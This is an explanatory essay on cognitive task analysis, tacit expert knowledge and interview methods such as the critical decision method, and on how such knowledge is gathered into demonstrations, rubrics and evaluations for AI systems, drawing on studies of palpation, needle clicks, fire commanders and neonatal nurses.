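# Cognitive task analysis and tacit expert judgment as training and evaluation data for AI

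## What tacit judgment is, and what data AI developers ask experts for

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a set of interview and observation methods for finding out what skilled people notice and decide while they work. It took shape in the 1980s, when psychologists wanted better training for technical jobs and computer scientists wanted programs that could advise like a specialist. AI developers now want much the same knowledge, and they pay experts to record their work, write standards for it and judge AI output. This knowledge was hard to collect in the 1980s and still is, because much of expertise is judgment by sight, sound or touch that experts use every day but have seldom had to explain.

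Feeling a patient's neck for a lump is a judgment of this kind. A thyroid nodule, a growth in the gland at the front of the throat, is usually harmless but sometimes cancerous. The doctor has to find it with the fingertips and decide how big and firm it is and whether it moves. In *Characterization of Medical Neck Palpation to Inform Design of Haptic Palpation Sensors*, Chan, Kawazoe and colleagues (2025) studied the examination using an interview, a set of videos and a force sensor. They wanted to design a glove that could transmit these sensations to a doctor somewhere else.

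The researchers interviewed an ear, nose and throat specialist with more than 40 years' practice. Asked why one finger is not enough, the specialist said that two fingers can work as a caliper to gauge a mass, and that pushing one against the other shows how freely the mass moves. The specialist also described going over the same area about three times, deeper each time. An interviewer therefore learns the reasons for a technique and the order of its steps. From ten training videos, the team identified five kinds of hand movement, including a poke, a push and pull and a "finger crawl", and three levels of pressure, which the coders judged by how far the fingers bent and the skin dented. The force sensor sat under a disc of artificial tissue with a 15-millimetre lump inside. Two doctors pressed down on the disc with up to 6 newtons (roughly the weight of 600 grams) and dragged sideways with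 up to 3. The interview and videos had not revealed what the sensor showed, which was that the sideways force did not vary consistently with the downward force and that the relation differed between the two doctors.

The specialist, the people in the videos and the two doctors at the sensor were different people, so the study cannot show whether what any one doctor says matches what that doctor's hands do. It also did not test whether anybody could find the lump. None of the three records captures how a nodule feels compared with a normal neck, although the whole examination depends on feeling that difference.

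### Tacit knowledge, cues and elicitation

Knowledge of that last sort is tacit, meaning that it shows in what a person does but the person has not put it into words, or cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the idea famous. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how to keep balance and still ride without trouble. People still quote his line "we can know more than we can tell," from the later *The Tacit Dimension*.

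"Has not" and "cannot" are different troubles. If a welder has simply never had occasion to mention the sound of a good arc, a patient interviewer may get it in an afternoon. If the welder cannot say what the difference is, no interview will help, though a microphone might. Polanyi allowed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but thought them always incomplete, because a learner who has practised the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together. (Theories disagree about why knowledge stays tacit, and so about which trouble is the common one.)

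A perceptual judgment is a decision based on seeing, hearing or feeling a difference, such as deciding whether a weld is sound or a tissue is about to tear. A cue is a perceivable feature the expert uses, knowingly or not, to reach the judgment. Elicitation means getting experts to reveal knowledge, by interviewing and prompting them or by having them point, sort or perform.

Even a long list of cues may not be enough to identify something. Polanyi's example was the British police, who in the 1960s kept slides of 550 facial features. A witness picked the eyes, lips and chin that came closest, and the police combined them into a likeness, which they used only as one clue among others. Some witnesses who could not recognise a suspect from a photograph immediately picked the same person out of a line-up.

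### Where cognitive task analysis came from

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) has one of its roots in training. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) links demand for such methods to mechanisation, as machines took over more of the physical work and left people with the complicated decisions, which a supervisor cannot observe with a stopwatch. By 1985, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh were using CTA for the US Air Force to improve technical training and testing.

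The other root is the expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions from stored rules. To build one, somebody had to get the rules from the specialist. Patel and Shortliffe (2014), in *Human-Intensive Techniques*, note that cognitive scientists call this work knowledge elicitation and computer scientists often call it knowledge engineering. Today's AI developers are again asking experts for knowledge that a machine can use, but they have more money and are building a different kind of machine.

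Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide a CTA project into elicitation, analysis and representation. Representation produces the table, map or list of cues and strategies that other people will use. They distinguish CTA from the older critical incident technique, which asks what a person did in a particular event, whereas CTA uses the event to find out what the person noticed, expected and weighed up. They also say that CTA probes unconscious thinking and perceiving. That is a large claim for a method that relies mostly on what people say, and an interview alone can't verify it.

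Most practitioners use the term CTA to mean interview methods. Gary Klein and colleagues published the best-known one, the critical decision method (CDM), in 1989. The interviewer asks an expert to recall one real, difficult incident, then goes over it several times with set probe questions to learn which cues the expert noticed and what else the expert might have done. Militello helped develop a lighter set of interviews, applied cognitive task analysis, for people with no background in psychology.

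In think-aloud methods, the expert talks while doing the task, and the researcher codes the transcript afterwards. In concept sorting, the expert groups cards, pictures or objects and then says what each group has in common. In formal modeling, the researcher writes out the expert's goals, knowledge and rules as an explicit structure, sometimes a running program, and checks whether it makes the same decisions as the expert. To study how a doctor judges neck lumps, a researcher could interview the doctor about a nodule that colleagues had missed, record the doctor's commentary during an examination, ask the doctor to sort twenty silicone lumps by feel, or write rules for referral and check whether they predict the doctor's own referrals.

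### Demonstrations, rubrics and evaluations

AI models have already read most of what experts have written, but AI companies still need experts, partly to provide feedback. A program can check automatically whether a piece of code runs, so models have been able to learn programming by trial and error. Few other kinds of work have such a test. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write the missing tests, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". One writer, under the pseudonym Katya, described joining several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to do broadly similar work, according to a trade press report,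 PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

At the end, Katya wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points, that someone uses to grade a piece of work. A rubric for a hand-thrown bowl might give three points for a wall of even thickness and two for a foot that sits flat. The expert has to state the criteria, so the rubric leaves out whatever the potter cannot put into words. A criterion is also useless if the grader cannot detect whether the work meets it.

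A demonstration is a recording of what a skilled person sensed and did, from which an AI system learns to act. The expert does the work in its real setting and doesn't need to explain it. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of first-person video for training robots, includes people stitching shoe soles by hand, in a category that its makers rate as hard. Such recording now also happens in ordinary factories. A woman who packs aprons in Karur, India, for $90 a month told NPR that nobody had explained why she was wearing a camera (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026).

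*TacClip* (2026) warns that purely visual or motion recordings can leave out forces on which the task depends. In pottery, for example, a master can show an apprentice where to put the hands, and either of them can describe it, but *Traditional craftspeople are not copycats* explains that hand position does not determine the pressure on the clay, which shapes the pot. So some researchers measure force as well. *TacOT* (2026) used a data glove with a force sensor at each fingertip. Other researchers put sensors in the tool. *Tool use as distributed cognition* built strain gauges and a motion sensor into the handle of a jeweller's file and recorded an experienced silversmith filing the edge of a metal strip.

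An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks with a scoring method, and it measures what an AI system can do. Take two hundred photographs of welds, have the system pass or reject each one, and count how often it matches the inspectors. The inspectors need not give reasons. Their verdicts do have to be right, since an error in the answer key marks a good system down and a bad one up. (A rubric can also supply the scoring, where the task is to produce something and there is no single right answer.)

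Public evaluations of this kind cover little manual work. Mercor, which sells expert data and so has an interest in finding gaps, indexes 29 benchmarks in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. Only 208 of 923 US occupations have even one task with five or more test prompts in those benchmarks. Twelve job families, nearly all of them office, professional or technical, account for 193 of the 208. By subtraction, the other ten families, which include construction, manufacturing, repair, farming and cooking, have about 15 covered occupations out of 382.

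### Naming a cue, describing it, recording it

People use "capturing" expertise loosely to mean three different things: an expert names a cue, someone describes it well enough for another person to use, or someone records it in a form that can be used to train or grade a machine. Any of these can happen without the others.

In spinal anaesthesia, the doctor advances a thin needle without seeing its tip until it pierces the dura, the membrane around the spinal cord, and often feels a "click" as it goes through. This sensation has been called a click since 1951. From the name, a trainee learns that there is something to feel for, but little about what it feels like.

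In *Recognition and differentiation of dural puncture click sensation*, Utsumi, Hascilowicz and colleagues (2021) asked 70 physicians to push seven types of needle through plastic film, and 20 physicians to push them through pig dura, and to score each click from 0 to 10. Each physician first punctured the membrane with a reference needle, and that click, rather than a verbal description, defined a score of 10. A score of 6 is therefore meaningful only to someone who has felt the reference click. Polanyi had already recognized this weakness in defining something by pointing to an example, because the learner has to work out what the pointing does not convey.

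Then a testing machine drove the same types of needle through the same materials at constant speed and logged the force, which builds up and then drops at the puncture. The physicians' scores rose with the size of the largest drop, by one point for every 0.30 newtons on film and every 0.21 newtons on pig dura. A machine can use this measurement. However, the needles ran through an introducer in a sponge block, with no skin, muscle or ligament, and nobody tested whether a novice who had the description, or a device that had the force signal, would stop at the right depth.

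Craft more often gets stuck at the second achievement. *(De)composing Craft (2025)* argues that most craft documentation gives the steps to a finished object and omits the improvising along the way. The paper presents a notation for those adjustments, tried with seven expert crocheters. This is a start on describing know-how for other people, but it gives a machine little to learn from. The silversmith's file is the reverse case, because its sensors record every stroke, including differences that silversmiths may never have named.

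### Correlation, agreement, reliability and validity

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise and fall together exactly). In the needle study, the researchers reported the square of the correlation, R², which is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. R² was 0.86 for film and 0.88 for pig dura, equivalent to correlations of about 0.93 and 0.94.

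Those figures are high, but they compare the average score for each needle with the average force, so each is based on seven data points. The average score from 70 doctors measures force well, but a single doctor's score is only a rough measure. On the film, one 25-gauge needle received every score from 1 to 9.

Agreement is a different matter from correlation. Two judges can correlate perfectly while one always scores three points lower. For verdicts such as pass and fail, the simple measure is the percentage of cases on which the judges agree, but that flatters them when one verdict is common. Suppose two inspectors each pass 90% of welds. They would agree on 82% by luck alone. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

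kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two inspectors agree on 90% of welds, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chan and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement between the two researchers who labelled hand movements in the neck videos. When it fell below 0.61, they rewrote the definitions and relabelled the videos until it passed 0.80.

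A judgment is reliable if the same judge on another day, or another judge on the same day, gives the same answer. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The high kappa in the neck study shows that two people could apply the labels reliably, but it doesn't show whether a finger crawl finds nodules. Doctors' own palpation can be unreliable. *Development and Validation of a Wearable Softness Sensor Based on Fingernail Deformation* cites research showing that agreement between examiners is not necessarily high.

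Instruments improve reliability more easily than validity. A force sensor gives nearly the same reading every time, but that reading may not measure skill. *Simulator-Based Metrics for Quantifying Vascular Palpation Skill for Cannulation* found that better performers pressed more lightly when feeling for a blood vessel. Earlier studies of breast and rectal examination had found that better performers pressed harder, and one pilot study found no link between force and correct diagnosis. The same force can therefore indicate high skill in one examination and low skill in another. Experts' verdicts can also be reliable without being valid. Weld inspectors who trained in the same shop may agree on every weld and all miss the same defects. An AI system that learned to match their verdicts would score perfectly against them, and its errors would go unnoticed until someone cut the welds open.

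## What theories say experts can put into words

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much tacit knowledge experts could put into words if asked. The disagreement matters to anyone planning an interview, because an expert who has no answer may guess, and a guess can look just like knowledge in a transcript.

### Automatization

According to the automatization account, much expertise starts as stated rules, which practice turns into procedures that people carry out without conscious attention. For example, someone learning to drive has to think about the clutch, usually in the instructor's words, but after twenty years changes gear without thinking about it.

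In *ACT*, a summary of a long-running theory of human thinking, Anderson (1996) separates declarative knowledge, such as the fact that 3 + 4 = 7, from procedural knowledge. Procedural knowledge consists of production rules of the form "if this is the goal and these are the conditions, do that". Anderson estimated that people need about 500 such rules to write recursive programs (programs that call themselves), and found that each rule improves gradually with practice. Richard Clark and David Feldon, who study instruction, applied the idea to CTA. They argued that experts skip steps when explaining a procedure because those steps no longer need attention, and that they don't notice the omissions.

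If this is right, an expert's unprompted account should have gaps, mainly at the steps the expert has practised most, and prompting should fill some of them. Researchers test the first prediction by measuring the omission rate, which is the share of steps on a combined list that one expert leaves out.

In the 1996 version of Anderson's theory, however, people form production rules mainly by copying worked examples, and abstract instruction only helps them along. Someone who learned that way may never have been able to state the rules, even as a beginner. A surgeon who began with a textbook should therefore be able to put more of their rules into words when questioned than a potter who began by watching another potter.

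Britain had this problem in 1940, when it needed people who could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones at a glance. A few enthusiasts could already do it, but according to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing*, they didn't know how they had learned the skill or how to teach it, so the new training centres had to work out their methods partly by trial and error.

### Attention

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave a more exact account of what people can report. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once. People can report those things, and any part of them that has passed into long-term memory and can still be retrieved. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report getting 315 as an intermediate step, but someone adding 3 to 4 can report only the 7, because the answer comes straight from memory.

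Recognition works like the second sum. It may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only the result reaches short-term memory. Most details of movement also bypass short-term memory. With practice, people can report even less. Ericsson and Simon compared practice to compiling a computer program, which makes the program run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. In one experiment they cite, people used linking words to learn pairs of items, and those who practised for ten extra trials reported fewer links.

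An inspector recognizes an unsound weld by sight, so they may be able to report the verdict but nothing that led to it.

How the interviewer asks also matters. Ericsson and Simon found that thinking aloud generally slows people down a little but doesn't change how they do the task. Explaining their thinking does change it, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. In one unpublished study, clinical psychologists who had to explain their judgments took two or three times as long, and a statistical model of their earlier judgments predicted the new ones less well.

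Questions asked after a task work best when they concern one particular occasion and come soon after it. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to construct a theory. In a study from the 1960s, a boy playing a wheel-of-fortune game had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win. The researchers asked him how the winning and losing patterns differed, and he said he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns. An interviewer who pushes an expert past "I don't know" may collect similarly inaccurate cues.

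These theories partly support the critical decision method. Interviewers rightly ask about one real incident, but it may be years old. They also ask what else the expert might have done, which the expert may never have considered at the time.

Even an honest and accurate report can be too incomplete to use. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments in which people learned to sort examples of a concept and wrote down their rules, in about eight words on average. A week later, they and a group of strangers sorted examples using those notes. The note-writers' second sorting matched the strangers' more closely than it matched their own first one. All the sortings were fairly similar, so the notes were useful, but the note-writers had evidently known more than they wrote down. Longer descriptions might have worked better.

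### Plausible causes

Polanyi thought that we know more than we can tell. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that the reverse also happens. On their account, people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause it and reporting that, rather than by looking back at the process that produced it.

In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered. People will even defend choices they never made. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then sometimes presented the other face as the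 one they had picked, and participants explained why it was more attractive.

The stocking study shows only that people miss an influence they would never suspect. Nisbett and Wilson report another experiment that is more useful here because it included a control. Participants read a job application in which researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

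For ratings of intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, so the participants' accuracy need not have come from self-knowledge. For the other three ratings, participants' reports correlated between −0.31 and 0.14 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common beliefs, which happened to be right about intelligence.

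They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation. An auto mechanic can probably say accurately how he tells ignition trouble from carburettor trouble, but perhaps only because the trade teaches the rule. Someone who pays to record his answer may get only what is already in the manual.

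Ericsson and Simon had a good reply to much of this evidence. Many of the experiments asked people why they had behaved as they did, or how they would have behaved in other conditions, which they could not have answered from memory of the event. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that interrupting people during a judgment, or coaching them to watch for it, might produce better reports. Researchers still dispute whether a careful report of one's own judgment is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

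Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can report fairly accurately how they weigh attributes when making choices. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who tried to estimate a participant's weights saw all of that person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, but their average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes.

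So Nisbett and Wilson's more sweeping claims look too pessimistic, at least for everyday choices. The implications for perceptual experts are less clear. About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, though the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. More importantly, the attributes were named on the screen. Participants had to say how much kitchen quality mattered to their choice, but they didn't have to work out that they were judging kitchen quality. A doctor feeling a neck for lumps has no such list, and identifying the cues may be most of the task.

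### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argued that people use "tacit" for three different things. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for social reasons, such as when an expert keeps a trick secret, assumes that everybody knows it, or has never been asked about it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living among the people who have it. Cycling in traffic requires this kind of knowledge because the rider has to understand what other road users expect, which varies between cities.

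Only relational knowledge should be easy to elicit in an interview. Somatic knowledge might still be built into a machine, since Collins saw no barrier in principle to writing down the physics of balance, even though a human rider could not use the equations. Recording one expert is a poor way to capture collective knowledge. Suppose a furniture restorer leaves some scratches on an old table because buyers currently like signs of age. A video can show which scratches the restorer leaves, but it will mislead once buyers' tastes change.

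Collins's scheme is useful for planning, but it is easy to apply only after the interview, by labeling whatever the expert could explain as relational knowledge and the rest as somatic or collective. Any result would then fit the scheme. To test it, researchers would have to sort the items into kinds before the interview and then check which ones the expert could put into words.

### Facts that people can only show

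Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, think "putting into words" is ambiguous, while the accounts so far mostly treat it as straightforward. They describe a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can't informatively describe how he does it. He can still swing his fists in front of a left-hander and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". If words such as "this" count, he has stated what he knows, and if they don't, plenty of ordinary factual knowledge can't be stated either.

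Stanley and Krakauer hold that skill always includes some knowledge of facts, at least about what to do to start the action. The standard evidence against this view comes from H.M., a patient who could form no lasting new memories after brain surgery. Over three days he got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. They answer that he had improved only his motor acuity, meaning how precisely he carried out a movement. Skill at tennis also requires choosing the right shot, which takes knowledge.

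On this view, only some perceptual judgment counts as skill. They compare motor acuity to perceptual acuity, such as telling apart the angles of two lines, and deny that such acuity is a skill or requires factual knowledge. They do count wine tasting and radiology as skills, because the expert has to decide between relevant factors. A radiologist should therefore be able to show which shadow mattered, but may have nothing to state or show about how the eye separated it from the background.

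Pointing can work only if the judgment depends on some feature to point at, and experts often feel that it does not. Birdwatchers, for example, can identify a species by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", without being able to say what that look consists of. Horsey argues that such judgments still rest on separate cues, which are hidden from introspection, and that a teacher can draw attention to them. Part of the evidence is an analogy with reading. Practised readers feel that they take in whole words, yet when asked whether "rows" is a flower they often say yes, which suggests that they are turning letters into sounds. Horsey also describes a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

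### Dreyfus's reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts have no rules, not even hidden ones. In a passage that Stanley and Krakauer quote, he compares rules to training wheels, which a child stops using after learning to ride. In his view, an expert responds to thousands of special cases, each in its own way. He thought that experts who are asked for a rule fall back on what beginners learn, and that they perform worse if they act on it.

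Dreyfus has some experimental support, since skilled performers do worse when they monitor their movements step by step. But that shows only that attending to a rule interferes with performance. Such monitoring would also disrupt a compiled procedure of the kind Ericsson and Simon describe. Experts also keep changing their technique. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, sides with Stanley and Krakauer and argues that athletes rely on factual knowledge to maintain and improve their skill as well as to acquire it. If so, the best time to interview experts may be while they are relearning something.

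Under nearly all of these accounts, probing should make experts say more, so a longer interview transcript is not enough to show which one is right. A fair test has to check whether the added words match what the expert does and whether an outsider could have guessed them. The table shows what to expect under each account. Few of these writers discussed all four situations, so several entries are extrapolations from their reasoning.

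| Account | Asked freely | Probed | Asked to point | Simply recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatization | Expert skips well-practised steps | Expert recovers some, especially if formally taught | Acting out the task may bring back more | Recording includes the skipped steps |
| Attention | Thinking aloud is accurate but omits recognition and fine movement | Helps soon after one occasion; general questions bring guesses | Expert can show the object, perhaps not the feature | Recording may hold cues the expert never attended to |
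| Plausible causes | Expert gives the textbook or common-sense reason | Longer answer, no better than an outsider's guess | Expert points to a plausible feature | Varying the cues and recording choices reveals the real causes |
| Three kinds (Collins) | Expert omits what seems obvious | Only relational knowledge comes out readily | Helps with some somatic knowledge | Captures somatic knowledge, misses much collective knowledge |
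| Facts shown by pointing | Description runs out early | Little more comes out in words | Expert succeeds | Recording shows the action but not which part matters |
| Dreyfus | Expert recites beginners' rules | More rules; following them harms performance | Expert shows one case at a time | Best source, given enough cases |

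## What critical decision interviews bring out

Gary Klein's company developed the critical decision method (CDM) in the 1980s while interviewing officers who commanded fire crews. Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that interviewers ask about unusual incidents that went well only because somebody experienced was in charge. These incidents fall between routine work and completely new problems. Experts have little to say about routine work because they do it automatically. A completely new problem shows how they reason in general, but they are beginners at it.

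### Going over one incident

The interviewer and the expert begin by choosing an incident. Interviews with fire officers took about two hours each, and Klein and MacGregor usually wanted an incident from the previous three months. Good candidates involved an unusual risk to life, a departure from standard procedure or an error of judgment. The officer first told the whole story, and the interviewer interrupted as little as possible so that questions would not shape the officer's view of what mattered.

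Next they build a timeline of what happened, how long each stage lasted and what the officer knew at the time. Drawing a map of the scene often helps. Retracing the events also brings back details missing from the first telling, and Klein and MacGregor cite research in which a similar approach helped eyewitnesses give accurate testimony.

On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each decision point, any moment when somebody could have acted differently, whether or not the officer thought of it at the time. The interviewer asks what the officer was trying to achieve, what they knew, how they knew it and how sure they were. The interviewer also asks what else the officer could have done, whether they were following a rule, what a less experienced officer might have done, and about similar past incidents. One commander had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that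 crashed into the street after its supports burned away.

Interviewers ask "what if" questions last. In a study of wildland firefighters, they asked what might have happened if a leader had not taken a particular action, and the answers showed what the leader had expected the fire to do. These answers are less reliable than the rest because they can't come from memory of the event.

Doing all this well takes skill that interviewers themselves find hard to explain. Koh, Koedinger and colleagues (2015), in *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews*, analysed eight interviews that one expert interviewer held with six biologists, using a related method that works through a procedure instead of an incident. The interviewer spoke 473 times, 171 of them to check what the biologist had just said, usually by paraphrasing it. The interviewer tended to ask a further question when a biologist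 used verbs such as "determine" and "decide", because these often covered a judgment that the biologist had not explained. A CDM handbook that Koh and colleagues cite similarly advises interviewers to ask more when an expert says "we just knew". This advice is reasonable up to a point, but an expert pressed too hard may start to guess.

Klein and MacGregor print one of their interviews as a story. Eighteen months earlier, a fire chief had gone to a tanker truck that had overturned and caught fire on a highway ramp during the morning rush. He had never dealt with a tanker fire before. Sorted by decision point, his account looks like this:

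| Moment | What the chief noticed or learned | What he made of it | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way | Huge column of black smoke, away from the address the dispatcher gave | The address was wrong | Drove to the smoke and later corrected the address by radio |
| Arrival | Tanker on its side, in flames, split along its length; a second tanker about 50 feet behind | Less danger of explosion than if the tank had split in half | Helped to move the injured driver away and asked about the load |
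| About 30 seconds later | Driver said it was a full load of jet fuel | Water alone would not be enough (implied) | Called for a foam unit, a rescue unit and police to stop the traffic |
| First crews at work | Intense fire, but burning straight up | Unlikely to spread much; the saddle tanks or other pockets of fuel might explode | Held the crews back until protective streams of water were in place |
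| Foam going on, fire nearly under control | A storm sewer behind him exploded into flame | Burning fuel was in the sewers, and this was more than he could manage alone | Called another alarm and gave the sewers to the next chief to arrive |

Another firefighter could use some of these cues straight away. For example, anyone close enough can see whether a tank has split along its length. But the account doesn't explain why the split made an explosion less likely, and without the reason a trainee would not know when the rule fails. The chief's judgment that the fire would not spread much is harder to pass on. He mentioned that it was burning straight up, but he may also have relied on its colour, its sound or the wind, perhaps without knowing it.

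### Recognition-primed decisions

The table has no column for rejected options because the chief's story doesn't mention any. Klein and his colleagues repeatedly found that experts in the field rarely reported considering more than one option at a time. This surprised people trained in decision analysis, which holds that a good decision maker lists every possible action, estimates the probability and value of each outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected value.

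In Klein's alternative, the recognition-primed decision model, an experienced person recognizes a situation as typical of a kind they have met before. Recognizing it gives them a sense of what they can achieve, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what people usually do in such cases.

Klein and MacGregor describe three versions. In the simplest, the person takes the usual action. For example, a commander who realizes that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor calls a second alarm. With a little more time, the person first imagines carrying out the action, like a rescue team leader who pictures it once or twice before giving the order. In the most complicated version, the imagined action fails and the person moves on to the next most typical one. One commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass considered three options in turn, without comparing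 them side by side. He saw that the usual harness would not work, rejected another standard piece of equipment, then pictured using a ladder belt and went ahead.

The model appeals to people who work under time pressure, and it implies that interviewers should spend less time on how experts choose and more on how they assess a situation. But most of the evidence for it comes from what experts remember thinking. A commander who dismissed an alternative within half a second might not remember it, and the interview would then record one option when the commander had considered two.

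Klein and MacGregor found that the cues behind instant recognition were particularly difficult to obtain, as Ericsson and Simon's account would predict. Cues were easier to obtain when the officer had had time to deliberate. CDM therefore gets the least detail about the fast perceptual judgments that fit its own model best, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants perceptual cues.

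### Nurses in neonatal intensive care

The most influential evidence that CDM can recover perceptual cues comes from Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of 17 experienced nurses who looked after premature babies. These babies can become dangerously ill within hours, and the early signs are slight. The nurses first described incidents in their own words and then answered CDM probes, which brought out more signs of illness than the free accounts had. Of 70 cues that the nurses used to recognize sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 25 did not appear in the medical and nursing literature.

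That is a better result than a longer transcript would be, because the nurses can't simply have been repeating their textbooks. It partly meets Nisbett and Wilson's demand that a report should beat an outsider's guess. However, a cue can be missing from the literature because researchers have overlooked it or because it doesn't predict infection. To find out which, researchers would have to check many babies for the cue, record the results before anyone knew the diagnosis, and then see which babies were infected.

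The other study concerned necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection in which part of the bowel dies. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) cites death rates of 20% to 40% among babies who got it. Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals. Fourteen had at least five years' experience in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had one to three years' experience.

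Each interview lasted from 90 minutes to two hours. Militello asked every nurse for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, one in which they had suspected it wrongly, and one in which they had missed the early signs or attributed them to something else. Including the mistakes was a good precaution, since people who describe only their successes will make any cue look reliable. She divided the roughly 31 incidents into 117 successive assessments of the babies and counted the cues the nurses mentioned at each of four levels of concern.

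The cues fell into three groups:

| Early signs in the gut | Signs of infection | Late signs in the gut |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling belly | Change of color | Sudden worsening of any early sign |
| Milk left in the stomach after feeding | Poor circulation | Discolored belly |
| Traces of blood in the stool, found by a test | Less or more activity than usual | Hard or tender belly |
| Visible loops of bowel | More pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart | No bowel sounds |
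| Vomiting | Unstable temperature, or a change in the oxygen needed | Visible blood in the stool |
| | "Look of the baby" | |

An experienced nurse who sees one or two early gut signs starts to suspect the disease and watches for more. If two or more appear together with signs of infection, the nurse usually goes to a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop the feeds. If any late sign appears, the nurse calls the doctor immediately.

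Militello reports that nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but mostly in a single list that concentrated on the belly and did not separate early signs from late ones. The interviews in this study therefore added more about how to use the cues than about new ones: which come first, which matter in combination, and what to expect next if the suspicion is right. Experienced nurses also judged each sign against the particular baby and checked the chart for a harmless explanation. Much of this could help a trainee or a programmer designing an alarm.

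The interviews don't measure how accurate these rules are. Militello notes that almost every early sign will appear at some point during a baby's stay, whether or not the baby has the disease, so a nurse who followed the rules might raise the alarm far too often. The interviews can't show how often, because they cover only the babies the nurses remembered, and Militello did not check the rules against hospital records.

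She was also surprised to find few differences between the experienced nurses and the newer ones. She suggests that two years on the ward may be enough to learn the strategies. That could be right, but the experienced nurses may also have been better at seeing the signs, which the interview could not pick up. Two nurses can both say they look for a change of color, and one may notice it an hour before the other.

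### Memory, agreement and "poor color"

With critical decision interviews, errors can arise when the expert recalls the incident, when the analyst codes the transcript, or when someone else tries to use the result.

The most familiar worry is that people rebuild events as they recall them. A nurse who knows that the baby turned out to have an infection may remember being more suspicious than she was. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge another bias, that vivid incidents come to mind more readily than typical ones. They argue that memory for critical incidents seems to be quite good even after a year or more, because lives were sometimes at stake and people have since thought about the events and discussed them. But discussion can also alter a memory, and the fire chief had 18 months to tell the tanker story before the interview.

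Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt discussed the reliability of CDM in a 1998 review. One way to test it is to interview the expert again some months later and see whether the same decision points and cues come up. Something is wrong if they don't, but if they do, that shows only that the account is stable. A person who has told the same mistaken story for a year will probably tell it the same way again.

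Another way is to have two people code the same transcripts. Militello did this with 24 of the 117 assessments. Kappa was 0.81 for the cues, 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease and 0.50 for what the nurse did. The figure for actions is oddly low, since actions ought to be the easiest to identify. The figure for cues is high, so the coders could tell when a nurse had mentioned a change of color, though they did not have to recognize such a change themselves.

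Coders agree less about the interviewer's side of the conversation. Koh and colleagues used a scheme with 31 kinds of move, and kappa averaged 0.55 even though they counted only the moves that came up often. Klein and MacGregor call the analysis of decision points "largely inferential", so two analysts with the same transcript might well produce different tables of the tanker fire.

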